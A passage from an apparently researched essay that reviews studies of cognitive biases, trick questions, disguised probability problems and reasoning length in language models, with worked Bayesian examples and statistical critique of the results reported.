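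The evidence on choices is much weaker, however, because it rests on six questions, and repeating each one 100 times doesn't change that. Bini and colleagues' standard errors allow for this, at 12.7 points for the belief result and 12.1 for the preference result. With so few questions, the 95% intervals should be wider than usual. They run from about 12 to 69 points for beliefs and from −53 to +9 for preferences, so the fall in rational choices between generations could be due to chance. The fall from small to large recent models is better supported, because its interval, −56 to −8, excludes zero.

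One of the six questions is Ellsberg's urn, where all four large models preferred the known odds every time. Anyone who thinks this preference is reasonable would exclude the question, leaving five. The larger model also isn't always the more capable one. The study treats GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but lists a higher score for it on a broad exam of academic knowledge (88.7 against 86.5).

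Results for a single bias can also change completely with the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like answer to Bini and colleagues' question on loss aversion in 88 of 100 runs, but its average loss aversion score in Malberg and colleagues' tests was 0.01, which indicates almost no bias. A firmer answer would require dozens of different preference questions, each with two clearly equivalent versions.

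### Newer models

All the models in Bini and colleagues' study came out by 2024, and the best models now score more than 40 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another 2024 model, on Epoch AI's capability index. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, from June 2026, reports that the latest commercial models no longer made the bias-related errors that earlier studies found on the classic tests. This fits the trend in beliefs. Nobody seems to have published comparable results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

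Recent evidence on choices is more mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) estimated utility functions from models' decisions about whether to attempt tasks for profit. All the functions rose with money, as a rational agent's should, but the models became less cautious once in debt, much as prospect theory describes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that open-weight and leading models largely satisfied the usual conditions for expected utility when choosing between investment portfolios. But the order of the options affected their choices when two portfolios were nearly identical, and adding a third option could change their preference between the first two. Neither result shows whether newer models still treat identical gambles differently when one is described in terms of losses.

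Even a perfect score on a classic question may not show that a model avoids the error the question tests for. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested an AI decision model called Jev on the original conjunction problem and an edited version. Jev answered the original correctly in all 500 runs and the edited version incorrectly in all 500.

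## Do the gains survive when a familiar problem is disguised?

Jev's opposite results on the two versions of the conjunction problem raise a doubt about progress on classic tests. A model may have learned the answers to famous questions from its training data without learning to solve other questions like them. Disguised problems test for this, because a model that can really solve the original should do about as well when only the story and wording change.

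Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *Counterintuitive Problems in Discrete Probability*, published 20 probability problems that tempt people towards a wrong answer, and disguised the ones they took from well-known sources. The taxi problem, for example, becomes a problem about apples. A basket holds 54 red apples and 6 green ones, and a blindfolded man who can tell the colours apart by touch 85% of the time takes one at random and says that it is green. The probability that he is right is

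$$\frac{0.85 \times 6}{0.85 \times 6 + 0.15 \times 54} = \frac{17}{44} \approx 0.39.$$

In a disguised version of the Linda problem, Linda is replaced by a dog called Hercules, and the model must judge whether he is more likely to be a bad dog or a bad but well-groomed dog.

### Textbook exercises and counterintuitive problems

In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, the same researchers gave these 20 counterintuitive problems to models from eight developers, along with 50 ordinary exercises from an Italian university textbook. They tested each developer's model with and without written reasoning, making 16 configurations, and asked every question four times. Average accuracy was 0.96 on the textbook exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive problems. ChatGPT 5.4 with written reasoning did best on the counterintuitive problems, at 0.84.

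Written reasoning made little difference on the textbook exercises, where nine of the 16 configurations scored above 99% anyway. It helped much more on the counterintuitive problems, except with Mistral Large 3.

The gap between 0.96 and 0.59 probably exaggerates how easily tempting answers mislead the models. A widely used textbook, or exercises very like the ones in it, may well be in the training data, which would raise scores on the textbook problems. Some of the counterintuitive problems are also harder. In one, Alice and Bob look at the same 100 hidden coins in different orders, and the first to see two heads wins. Alice wins about three quarters as often as Bob, but the researchers had to add up probabilities over almost 100 steps to show this. A model could avoid the tempting answer and still make a mistake in the calculation.

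At least one of the official answers is also open to dispute. A thief takes two plants at random from a greenhouse with 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and Bob sees that one of the two is a petunia. If he saw one particular plant, the other is a petunia with probability 1/2, because 50 of each kind remain. If he learned only that at least one is a petunia, the probability that both are is 1/3. Avena and colleagues accept only 1/2. The best model's score is also only a rough estimate, because with 20 problems its standard error is up to 8 percentage points.

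A better test compares classic problems with disguised versions. All the models did almost perfectly on the classic versions, except for Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. On the disguised versions, accuracy fell by more than 20% on average. The researchers call this token bias, meaning that a model does better when a question's wording resembles text it has seen in training. Most of the worst-performing configurations did not use written reasoning.

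The disguises didn't always work, since some of the stronger models named the original problem in their replies. A model that recognises a disguised problem may still be using a remembered solution, so the fall in performance could understate how much the models depend on memory. But seeing that a question about apples has the same structure as one about taxis is a large part of what people mean by understanding the problem.

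### A Monty Hall problem with the opposite answer

One of the changed problems is especially useful because a model that repeats the remembered answer to the original will get the new version wrong. In the original Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, which hide a car and two sheep (usually goats). The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a sheep and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching wins the car with probability 2/3, because it wins whenever the first choice was wrong.

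In the altered version, one of the sheep belongs to a billionaire who will pay a great deal to get it back, and the contestant wants this "golden" sheep rather than the car. The contestant can recognise it, but the host can't tell the two sheep apart. As before, the host opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if there are two. This time the door reveals the ordinary sheep. Whether the contestant should switch depends on how likely the host was to reveal the ordinary sheep after each possible first choice.

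| Behind the first door | Probability | Chance that the host reveals the ordinary sheep |
|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1, because the other doors hide the ordinary sheep and the car |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0, because the only other sheep is the golden one |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2, because the host picks one of the two sheep at random |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the golden sheep is behind the first door is

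$$\frac{1 \times \tfrac13}{1 \times \tfrac13 + 0 \times \tfrac13 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac13} = \frac{1/3}{1/2} = \frac23.$$

In 300 games, the host would reveal the ordinary sheep about 150 times, and in about 100 of those the contestant would already have picked the golden sheep. So staying wins with probability 2/3. Switching wins only if the first door hides the car, so its probability is 1/3.

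Several models answered that the contestant should switch, most likely because the text looked so much like the famous question. An arithmetic failure is a less plausible explanation, since the calculation is short and the same models could do far harder ones. This problem complicates the 20% figure because its answer changed along with its wording, so a mistake on it isn't quite the same as failing a problem in disguise. The researchers report leaving only one problem out of the comparison, their version of another paradox, which had become harder than the original.

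### Adding a wrong suggestion

The researchers also tested how easily a user could talk the models into a wrong answer. After each of the 20 problems, they added a note that began "My take" and gave an incorrect answer. In one experiment, the note contained only the answer that a person misled by intuition would probably give. In another, they added an argument for that answer, which they wrote based on common human fallacies. In the last, they used a wrong solution produced earlier by the best-performing model that had got the problem wrong.

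They measured the change relative to each model's original accuracy:

$$\Delta = \frac{A_{\text{with suggestion}}}{A_{\text{without}}} - 1.$$

The average fall was 11% with a bare answer, 7% with the researchers' own argument and 34% with the argument written by a model. A 34% fall would take a model from 0.59 to about 0.39. The difference between 11% and 7% is too small to interpret with so few problems, but 34% is clearly worse.

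The researchers suggest that wrong arguments from models are persuasive because they share the style and structure of correct ones. The models' mistakes may also be harder to spot because a strong model had already missed them, whereas the researchers' own arguments contained textbook fallacies that appear often in training data.

Every configuration did worse with suggestions, and written reasoning gave no clear protection. Giving some weight to another person's argument can be rational, but these problems have answers that a model can check, and the models could write up to 40,000 tokens per reply. Accuracy without suggestions was also a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model would lose. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus did well on the original problems but were very vulnerable to the model-written arguments, while Gemini 3 Flash was affected least. This vulnerability is a practical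 concern wherever one model checks another's work.

### Impossible errands

The car wash question is a different sort of trick because it has no famous original for a model to remember. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, attribute the mistake to "salience bias", meaning that the model focuses on a detail in the question, such as a distance of 50 metres, and overlooks an unstated requirement. They built the SaliTrap benchmark from 1,145 requests that can't be fulfilled, with an average of six numbers per request that suggest a calculation.

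In one of them, a user has 320 amusement-park tokens and wants to spend 28 of them, worth 10 yuan each, on 280 yuan of groceries. The supermarket takes 30 yuan off purchases over 200 yuan, and the user asks how much to pay and how much change to expect. The right response is that supermarkets don't accept amusement-park tokens. Other users want to carry sand in an open funnel, navigate by compass in a very strong magnetic field, or raise their score on an exam whose results are already out by starting to study the day after tomorrow.

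A model passes only if it points out the problem at once and doesn't go on to do the task. The table gives results for six of the 12 models.

| Model | Explained the problem and stopped | Noticed early but did the task anyway | Noticed late or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 22.9% | 49.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 28.6% |
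| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 51.8% |

(The paper defines the last column as replies with no objection at all, but for most models its percentages only add up if late objections count too.)

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate, and eight of the 12 models passed less than 30% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that resistance closely follows general reasoning ability. The top four models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, fit that conclusion well, but the rest fit it less well. For example, DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, ranked above the much newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

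These percentages can't be used to estimate how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers kept a request only if a strong model failed it. They tried each draft on one of four models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the model passed, another model rewrote the draft to hide the trap better. A model that fails only one request in a thousand would still score near zero on a benchmark made only of the requests it failed. The selection also lowers the scores of the four filter models relative to the others, so the lead of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 over most of the others is probably larger than the table suggests.

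Some of the failures are also debatable. GLM-5.1 identified the problem early in 71% of its replies, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.7 at 68%, but usually did the calculation anyway. A reply that warns the user about the tokens and then works out the price is wordy but hardly irrational. The paper also reports that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after identifying a trap. This figure excludes every case in which the model identified the trap and stopped, and including them lowers it to about 56%.

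### Does the model know better?

Wu and colleagues tested whether the models lacked the relevant common sense or had it but didn't use it. They took the cases in which four of the models had noticed a problem but carried on, and asked about them again in other ways. When they left out the errand and its numbers and asked only whether the impossible step was feasible, the models explained the problem correctly in 90 to 97% of cases. When they kept the original request but said that it contained an impossible premise, the rate was 90 to 99%. A milder hint worked nearly as well for three of the models, but the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was only 60%.

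This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models' original replies already showed knowledge of the problem. The experiment leaves out the requests where the replies showed no such knowledge, and a lack of knowledge is most plausible in those cases.

The researchers' prompt remedy is more informative because they tested it on all 1,145 requests. Before each request, they added a short instruction telling the model to check whether the tools, materials and conditions met the task's basic real-world requirements, and to say so and stop if they didn't. The pass rate rose from 25.9% to 57.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 13.4% to 42.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of replies without a timely objection fell from 27.1% to 0.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 43.0% to 5.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The instruction contained no facts about funnels or tokens, so the models must already have had most of the knowledge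 they needed.

Two other instructions helped less. Warning that the question might contain an impossible premise brought the pass rates to 47.8% and 34.7%. Requiring a verdict on feasibility before the rest of the reply brought them to 43.8% and 32.1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that this fixed format sometimes produced a perfunctory verdict that didn't affect what followed.

It is less clear that the instruction would help ordinary users. Every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so an instruction that made models object to everything could score just as well. A fair test would include sensible requests and count how often the model objected to those. Even with the best instruction, both models failed more than 40% of the time, though many of those failures must be replies in which the model identified the problem but carried on anyway.

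### SimpleBench catches up with people

Both of these studies tested models at about the same time, so they can't show how resistance to tricks changes over time. SimpleBench can, because its makers have tested successive models on the same questions since 2024. One of the public questions, in *Simple Bench Public*, describes how many ice cubes someone drops each minute into a pan that is frying an egg, and asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The realistic answer is zero because ice melts, although the question looks like an algebra problem.

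According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the test has 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs. Random guessing would score about 17%, and nine people averaged 83.7%.

SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* originally listed 13 models, all of which did worse than people. One of them, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, scored 41.7%. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%. In June 2026, a newsletter by Doroshenko reported that Claude Fable had overtaken Gemini 3.1 Pro for first place among models, 81.9% to 79.6%, and that people still scored slightly higher than Claude Fable.

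That lead seems to have disappeared by September. Tabbit, a browser company, copied the leaderboard on 8 September. Its page, *SimpleBench* (2026), lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%. It lists the standard GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%, almost exactly the human average. Tabbit warns that it could not recheck these numbers against the original.

Even if they are right, they don't show that the models have overtaken people. The nine participants answered only 25 questions each, for 225 answers in total. If those answers were independent, the 95% interval around the participants' 83.7% average would run from about 79 to 89%, and differences between participants make the true uncertainty larger. Claude Fable 5.1's score is 2.9 points above that average, which is within the interval. A fairer reading is that the best models are now level with this small group.

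The way SimpleBench presents its questions also helps the models. Its standard prompt tells the model that it is an expert who always picks "the most realistic answer", which is a strong hint not to trust the arithmetic. The list of answer options helps too. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* found that models did better when most of its questions came with options than they did without them. A user who asks about a car wash gives neither kind of help, so a high SimpleBench score is better evidence of what a model can do than of what it does by default.

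The improvement hasn't been steady either. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 17.8%, no better than guessing, while the older GPT-4 Turbo scored 25.1%. GPT-5.1 scored 53.2%, slightly below GPT-5 at 56.7%. New models usually do better, but a developer's newer model can be stronger overall without being harder to trick.

### Recalled patterns, or progress with a delay?

These results could mean that language models recall patterns instead of reasoning. Avena and colleagues come close to this view when they conclude that current models "are not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners". The golden sheep is their most convincing example, since a system that only recalled patterns would also give the remembered answer.

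But such a system should have failed most of the disguised problems, and the models didn't. Most of these problems asked for a number, and a model would be very unlikely to arrive at 17/44 by luck. A system can also depend on wording and still be reasoning. People do much better on Wason's cards when the rule is about roller coasters instead of vowels, and nobody concludes from this that people can't reason. The results do show that the models' reasoning is less general than their near-perfect scores on the classic versions imply.

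Alternatively, models may learn to solve trick questions as they become more capable, just later than other problems. The best evidence for this is SimpleBench, where the top score more than doubled in about two years. But developers may have trained their models on similar tricks, deliberately or not. Spiesberger and colleagues found narrow gains after practice on reworded test problems, which suggests that a model trained this way could become very good at SimpleBench's style of question and still fall for a new kind of trick.

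If models mainly recall patterns, the gap between familiar and disguised problems should persist as they improve, but if greater capability eventually lets them handle tricks, the gap should shrink. In Avena and colleagues' data, the gap was generally smaller for the stronger configurations, which favours the second explanation. But the stronger models were also the ones that recognised the original problems behind the disguises, so better recall could explain the smaller gap too. Several dozen problems like the golden sheep, where recognising the original leads to the wrong answer, would separate the two explanations much better than one can.

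The newest evidence mostly supports the idea of a delay. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote new questions that most people find easy for *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind benchmark. One asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They drafted the questions in May and June 2026 and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. By November, the five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single attempt. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers across 18 models came from questions about reading images, so relatively few involved text alone. But the filter was mild, and the models may have been getting most of these questions right from the start.

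The questions come in families of four close variants, and scores are lower when a model has to be right every time. By this measure, the top five models averaged 85.8%, and *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%. All five got at least one answer right in every family, so the leading models' errors on easy questions now come more from inconsistency than from inability.

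## Does longer reasoning remove the errors?

Written reasoning helped most models with counterintuitive probability problems, and a short instruction to check real-world requirements helped with impossible errands. These results suggest that many errors are hasty answers that a model would correct if it reasoned longer. Psychologists have long made a similar claim about people.

### Fast answers and slow corrections

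Dual-process theory distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, which psychologists often call System 1 and System 2. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) favours a version in which fast thinking supplies a default answer that stands unless slow thinking intervenes. In the bat-and-ball problem, the default is 10 cents, and a few seconds of arithmetic would correct it. If biases come from unchecked defaults, more deliberation should reduce them.

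Written reasoning looks a lot like slow thinking. A reasoning model can write a draft, check it and start again, unlike a model that answers at once. It also does more computation, because it runs once for every token it writes. If the analogy holds, a model's biases should shrink as its written reasoning gets longer.

The prediction that longer reasoning removes errors is doubtful even for people. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* describes experiments in which people answer quickly and then reconsider. Most of those who end up with the right answer gave it the first time. *The Dual Process model* outlines a revised theory in which some fast intuitions are already logical, and slow thinking that doesn't correct a bad intuition only serves to justify it. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues offered very high rewards to some of their 1,236 student participants in Nairobi. These students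 took 40% longer to answer, but did little or no better on tests of base-rate neglect, anchoring and two other biases. So if a model's biases persist despite longer reasoning, that doesn't show that the model differs from people.

### Six biases at different reasoning lengths

Kraishan designed the experiment on Malberg and colleagues' management scenarios to test this prediction. It used seven models from four families. It compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3, DeepSeek R1 with the non-reasoning DeepSeek V3, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched on and off. The reasoning models ran with requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens.

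Reasoning length increased much less than the token limits did. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437 tokens of reasoning at the 1,024 limit and only 620 at the 8,192 limit. GPT-5.1 wrote just under 120 at every limit above zero. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 averaged between 1,074 and 1,617 at every setting, including zero, because their reasoning can't be switched off. Kraishan therefore analysed the number of tokens each model actually wrote, and used the non-reasoning siblings of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 to represent zero reasoning.

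No family's reasoning model was less biased than its non-reasoning counterpart. The average magnitude of the bias score was 0.031 higher with reasoning (95% interval −0.010 to +0.074), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .157). The non-reasoning models had magnitudes of around 0.25, so even the most favourable end of that interval would be a tiny improvement. No model's bias reliably fell as its reasoning got longer. The only significant change in magnitude was a slight rise for GPT-5.1, whose results only compare no reasoning with a little.

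| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing project) | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |
| Availability (judging by what comes easily to mind) | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |

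Anchoring was the only bias that went in the same direction as in humans, and it did so in all seven models. On a scale from 0% to 100%, an anchoring score of 0.163 means that answers shifted about 16 percentage points towards an arbitrary number. Only anchoring and framing were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Kraishan also tried telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five questions, but only by 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the effect, and the drop narrowly missed significance (p = .057). With five questions, a test that counts only the direction of change can't reach the usual threshold, because five out of five has a two-sided probability of $2 \times 0.5^5 \approx 0.06$. Kraishan contrasts this instruction with extra reasoning, which didn't reduce anchoring, but the contrast is suggestive at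 best because neither effect was significant.

The experiment provides little evidence about long reasoning. Only Claude Haiku 4.5's reasoning length changed much with the limit, and that model stopped reasoning after several hundred tokens. None of the seven models tested is close to the most capable current models. Kraishan also notes that Knipper and colleagues found two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, to be more resistant to framing but not to other biases.

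The loss-aversion scores, which may not reflect errors at all, make up at least a third of the average magnitude. If reasoning made models calculate expected value better on those questions, the analysis could count the improvement as more bias. This explanation doesn't apply to framing, because calculating expected value would give the same answer for both descriptions. Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have overcorrected the models, but the experiment doesn't test this.

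### Predictable changes of mind

Bias scores compare final answers, so they don't show what happens during the reasoning. To study that, researchers can use a property of Bayes' rule, which is that a rational person may expect their estimate to change but can't expect it to rise or fall on average. Someone who gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning, but expects to say 70% after thinking it over, should say 70% now.

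The medical test shows why. A person's 1% chance of illness rises to about 9% after a positive result and falls to about 0.1% after a negative one. Of 10,000 people, 981 test positive, of whom 90 are ill, and 9,019 test negative, of whom 10 are ill. The average probability after the test is therefore

$$\frac{981}{10{,}000} \times \frac{90}{981} + \frac{9{,}019}{10{,}000} \times \frac{10}{9{,}019} = 1\%,$$

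the same as before it.

In December 2025, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a measure. (A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value equals its current one.) If $b_i$ is the model's initial belief on question $i$, as a probability, and $\Delta b_i$ is the change after reasoning, the score is the slope of a straight line fitted to the changes:

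$$M = \frac{\sum_i (\Delta b_i - \overline{\Delta b})(b_i - \overline{b})}{\sum_i (b_i - \overline{b})^2}.$$

A Bayesian's score should be close to zero. A positive score means beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to beliefs that start low, so the model's initial leanings get stronger. The researchers call this belief entrenchment.

One study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question. Some asked for forecasts of real events, some came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and some asked whether a conference should accept a paper. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself, with no special instructions, a prompt to think critically, or a prompt to argue only for its existing belief.

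With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 settings, and significantly so in 48. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for the Reddit questions. These scores are for a single step, and the effect can build up. If each step moved a belief 10.3% further from 50%, a belief of 60% would reach about 77% after ten steps. The prompt to think critically barely lowered the average score, from 0.075 with no prompt to 0.072. Debate reduced entrenchment, and DeepSeek R1 had much less of it than the other models.

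A positive score can be justified, because a forecaster whose first estimates are too cautious should move them further from 50%. The forecasting results still suggest a fault, since predictions were less accurate in settings with larger scores. But He and colleagues also found that updates moved predictions slightly closer to the truth overall, despite the entrenchment.

The measurement of belief is a bigger problem. GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and gave its own estimate of the probability after every step. Its estimates correlated well with those of two human judges (0.88 and 0.72), though each comparison covered at most 20 problems. If GPT-4o reacted too little to the first hints of an opinion and adjusted later, the score would be positive even if the model's view never changed. The three negative scores are also odd, because they all came from paper reviews in which the model was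 prompted to argue only for its existing belief, where entrenchment should have been strongest.

DeepSeek R1 was the only model in the main comparison trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Its lower score is weak evidence that such training helps, but the researchers say they did not study this kind of reasoning systematically.

### Looking for evidence against a guess

A model can also go wrong in choosing which evidence to look for. In 1960 Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers increase. Many people guessed a narrower rule, such as even numbers rising by two, and proposed sets like 8, 10, 12. These also fit the real rule, so they were told yes and kept their wrong guess. Six people got the rule right on their first announcement, and they had proposed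 far more sets that broke their own guess than the others had.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, ran a version of this game with eleven models, counting the reasoning and non-reasoning modes of Qwen3 separately. Each of the 80 games started with three numbers that fit four plausible rules. For example, 79, 43, 31 fits "all prime", "at least one prime", "all positive" and "non-increasing order". In each of 45 turns, the model stated its current guess at the hidden rule, proposed three numbers and was told whether they fit the rule. The researchers counted how often the model proposed numbers that did not fit its own guess.

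Three sizes of Qwen3 each played with reasoning on and off, so the two settings can be compared within the same model. The table shows the paper's ratios converted to percentages of all tests.

| Model | Found the rule, reasoning off | Found the rule, reasoning on | Tests that broke the guess, off | Tests that broke the guess, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 26% | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 42% | 16% |
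| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 33% | 12% |

With reasoning on, the models wrote over a hundred times as many tokens per turn and found more rules, but they tried less often to disprove their own guesses. They probably found more rules because they made better guesses from the evidence they had. These comparisons suggest the opposite of the claim in the paper's introduction that recent models with longer reasoning show less confirmation bias.

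Two prompts raised the average success rate of reasoning models from 42% to 56%. One told the model to pick a property of its last three numbers and propose numbers with the opposite property. The other told it to search for two complementary rules at once. For Qwen3-32B, the opposites prompt raised success from 41% to 61%, and the share of tests that violated its guess from 12% to 35%. Results for models without reasoning were mixed, so the prompts seem to require some reasoning to be effective.

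Jhaveri and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on its own choices from games with the opposites prompt. The effect carried over to competition mathematics. When the researchers told the model that its answer was wrong and allowed up to five retries, it solved 60% of one set of problems, up from 33% before the training. Qwen3-32B improved from 73% to 80%, which could be due to chance.

Proposing numbers that fit a guess is sometimes reasonable, because they can get a "no" and refute the guess if the hidden rule is narrower. The hidden rules in this study were mostly broad, which makes numbers that break the guess more informative, and models that proposed more of those numbers found more rules.

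### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Studies so far suggest that reasoning may not remove a bias. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found tasks on which longer reasoning makes answers worse. In one task, the model is told "You have an apple and an orange", given irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85 to 90% as it reasoned for longer. In its written reasoning, the model considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

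Famous problems caused a different mistake. In one question, models were told that in a room of $n$ people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and asked how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but the models often tried to solve the birthday paradox instead. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added more distractions, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

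Longer answers may be less accurate partly because a model that is stuck tends to write more. In one setup, Gema and colleagues let models choose their own length and compared short and long answers to the same question. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its answers got longer, but it did not fall when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. Claude Opus 4 got worse in both setups, which is better evidence that the reasoning itself lowered accuracy. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also compared answers by length, so its results have the same problem. Longer answers were less accurate on all four of its benchmarks when the prompt contained distracting material, but on only two without it.

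Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, report that the accuracy of a version of DeepSeek R1 on 60 competition problems peaked at 55.8% after 12,000 tokens and fell to 54.9% by 16,000. The paper's own counts don't match a drop of less than one point. Beyond 12,000 tokens, it lists 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right, a net loss of 55 answers on a 60-problem test.

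A more careful method cuts a model's reasoning off after each step and makes it answer immediately. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, did this mainly with small models that read images. Many reached the right answer early and then abandoned it, more often because of faulty logic or a misread image than an arithmetic mistake. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by up to 21%, but that requires already knowing the answer, and a model that answers after every step has many chances to be right by luck. Full reasoning still beat no reasoning in most cases. On mathematics problems with diagrams, one model scored 26.2% without reasoning and 52.8% with it.

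One possible reason errors persist through longer reasoning is that a model's early mistakes remain in the text it reads while writing the rest. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave models an incorrect draft solution and told them to check it before solving the problem themselves. On ten hard competition problems, accuracy fell from 52% to 18% for the small open model GPT-OSS-20B, but only from 88.8% to 88.1% for GPT-5. Many models still did worse when told the draft was wrong. In a number puzzle, their new solutions were also structured like the incorrect draft. Stronger models were much less affected on the mathematics problems, so this cause may matter less as capability rises.

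These failures don't show that overthinking is common. Gema and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks and had to design new tasks to produce one. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found little evidence that reasoning significantly reduced Qwen3's accuracy on easy questions, though it made the answers slower.

### Answers that a model can check

Reasoning helps most when a model can recognise a right answer once it has written one. Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability 0.3 and that attempts are independent. A model that makes five attempts and can tell which are correct will succeed with probability

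$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^5 \approx 0.83.$$

If a model generates several answers, each with a 0.3 chance of being correct, and can't tell which are correct, it has to pick one blindly, and its chance stays at 0.3. But in some problems it can check its answer. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, it can add its two prices and see whether they come to $1.10. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks strengthens the habit of checking.

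A model asked how much of a budget to spend on social media sees only one version of the question, so it can't observe that a different number in the prompt would have changed its answer. More reasoning can just as easily produce more arguments for the first figure it considered. Similarly, Stanovich and West found that intelligence helped people little with biases when they saw only one version of a problem.

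Tests of social judgement also show mixed effects. In *PerSo* (2026), which uses real-world persuasion scenarios, turning reasoning on lowered a mid-sized Qwen3.5 model's score on questions about people's intentions from 73.75% to 66.5%. He et al. found more entrenchment on value-laden questions than on forecasts, although a model can't check either kind of answer while it is reasoning. An explicit rule may make a judgement easier to check. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) added emotional stories to decisions governed by stated rules and found no significant shift in the decisions of either of two reasoning models.

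Being able to check an answer isn't enough if the model checks the wrong thing. It is easy to verify that an apple and an orange make two fruits, but Claude Opus 4 sometimes used its extra reasoning on irrelevant probabilities in the question. The Qwen3 models could test their guesses 45 times in each game, but with reasoning on they used most of those turns on numbers that already fit their guesses.

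## Are the beliefs and preferences of more capable models more consistent and better calibrated?

A model answers one version of a question without access to the answer it would give to another, so longer reasoning is unlikely to reveal a conflict between them. Some theorists still expect such conflicts to disappear as capability increases, because inconsistency causes needless losses that capable agents should avoid. Two thought experiments illustrate these losses: in the money pump, an agent loses money because its preferences are inconsistent, and in the Dutch book, because its beliefs are.

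### Money pumps and Dutch books

Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a dollar to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple. A trader offers it a cherry for the apple and a dollar, then a banana for the cherry and a dollar, then the apple for the banana and a dollar. The agent accepts every trade and ends up with the apple it started with and three dollars less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

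A Dutch book does the same to inconsistent beliefs. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.6 should consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. If they also give 0.6 to the event not happening, they will pay 60 cents for the opposite ticket. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they spend $1.20, receive $1, and lose 20 cents whatever happens.

The conjunction fallacy is just as expensive. Suppose a person assigns probability 0.5 to "Linda is a feminist bank teller" and 0.4 to "Linda is a bank teller." They will pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the first statement is true, and sell a ticket that pays $1 if the second is true for 40 cents. They lose 10 cents if both statements are true or both are false, and $1.10 if Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist. No set of bets like this can guarantee a loss for someone whose probabilities obey the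 axioms.

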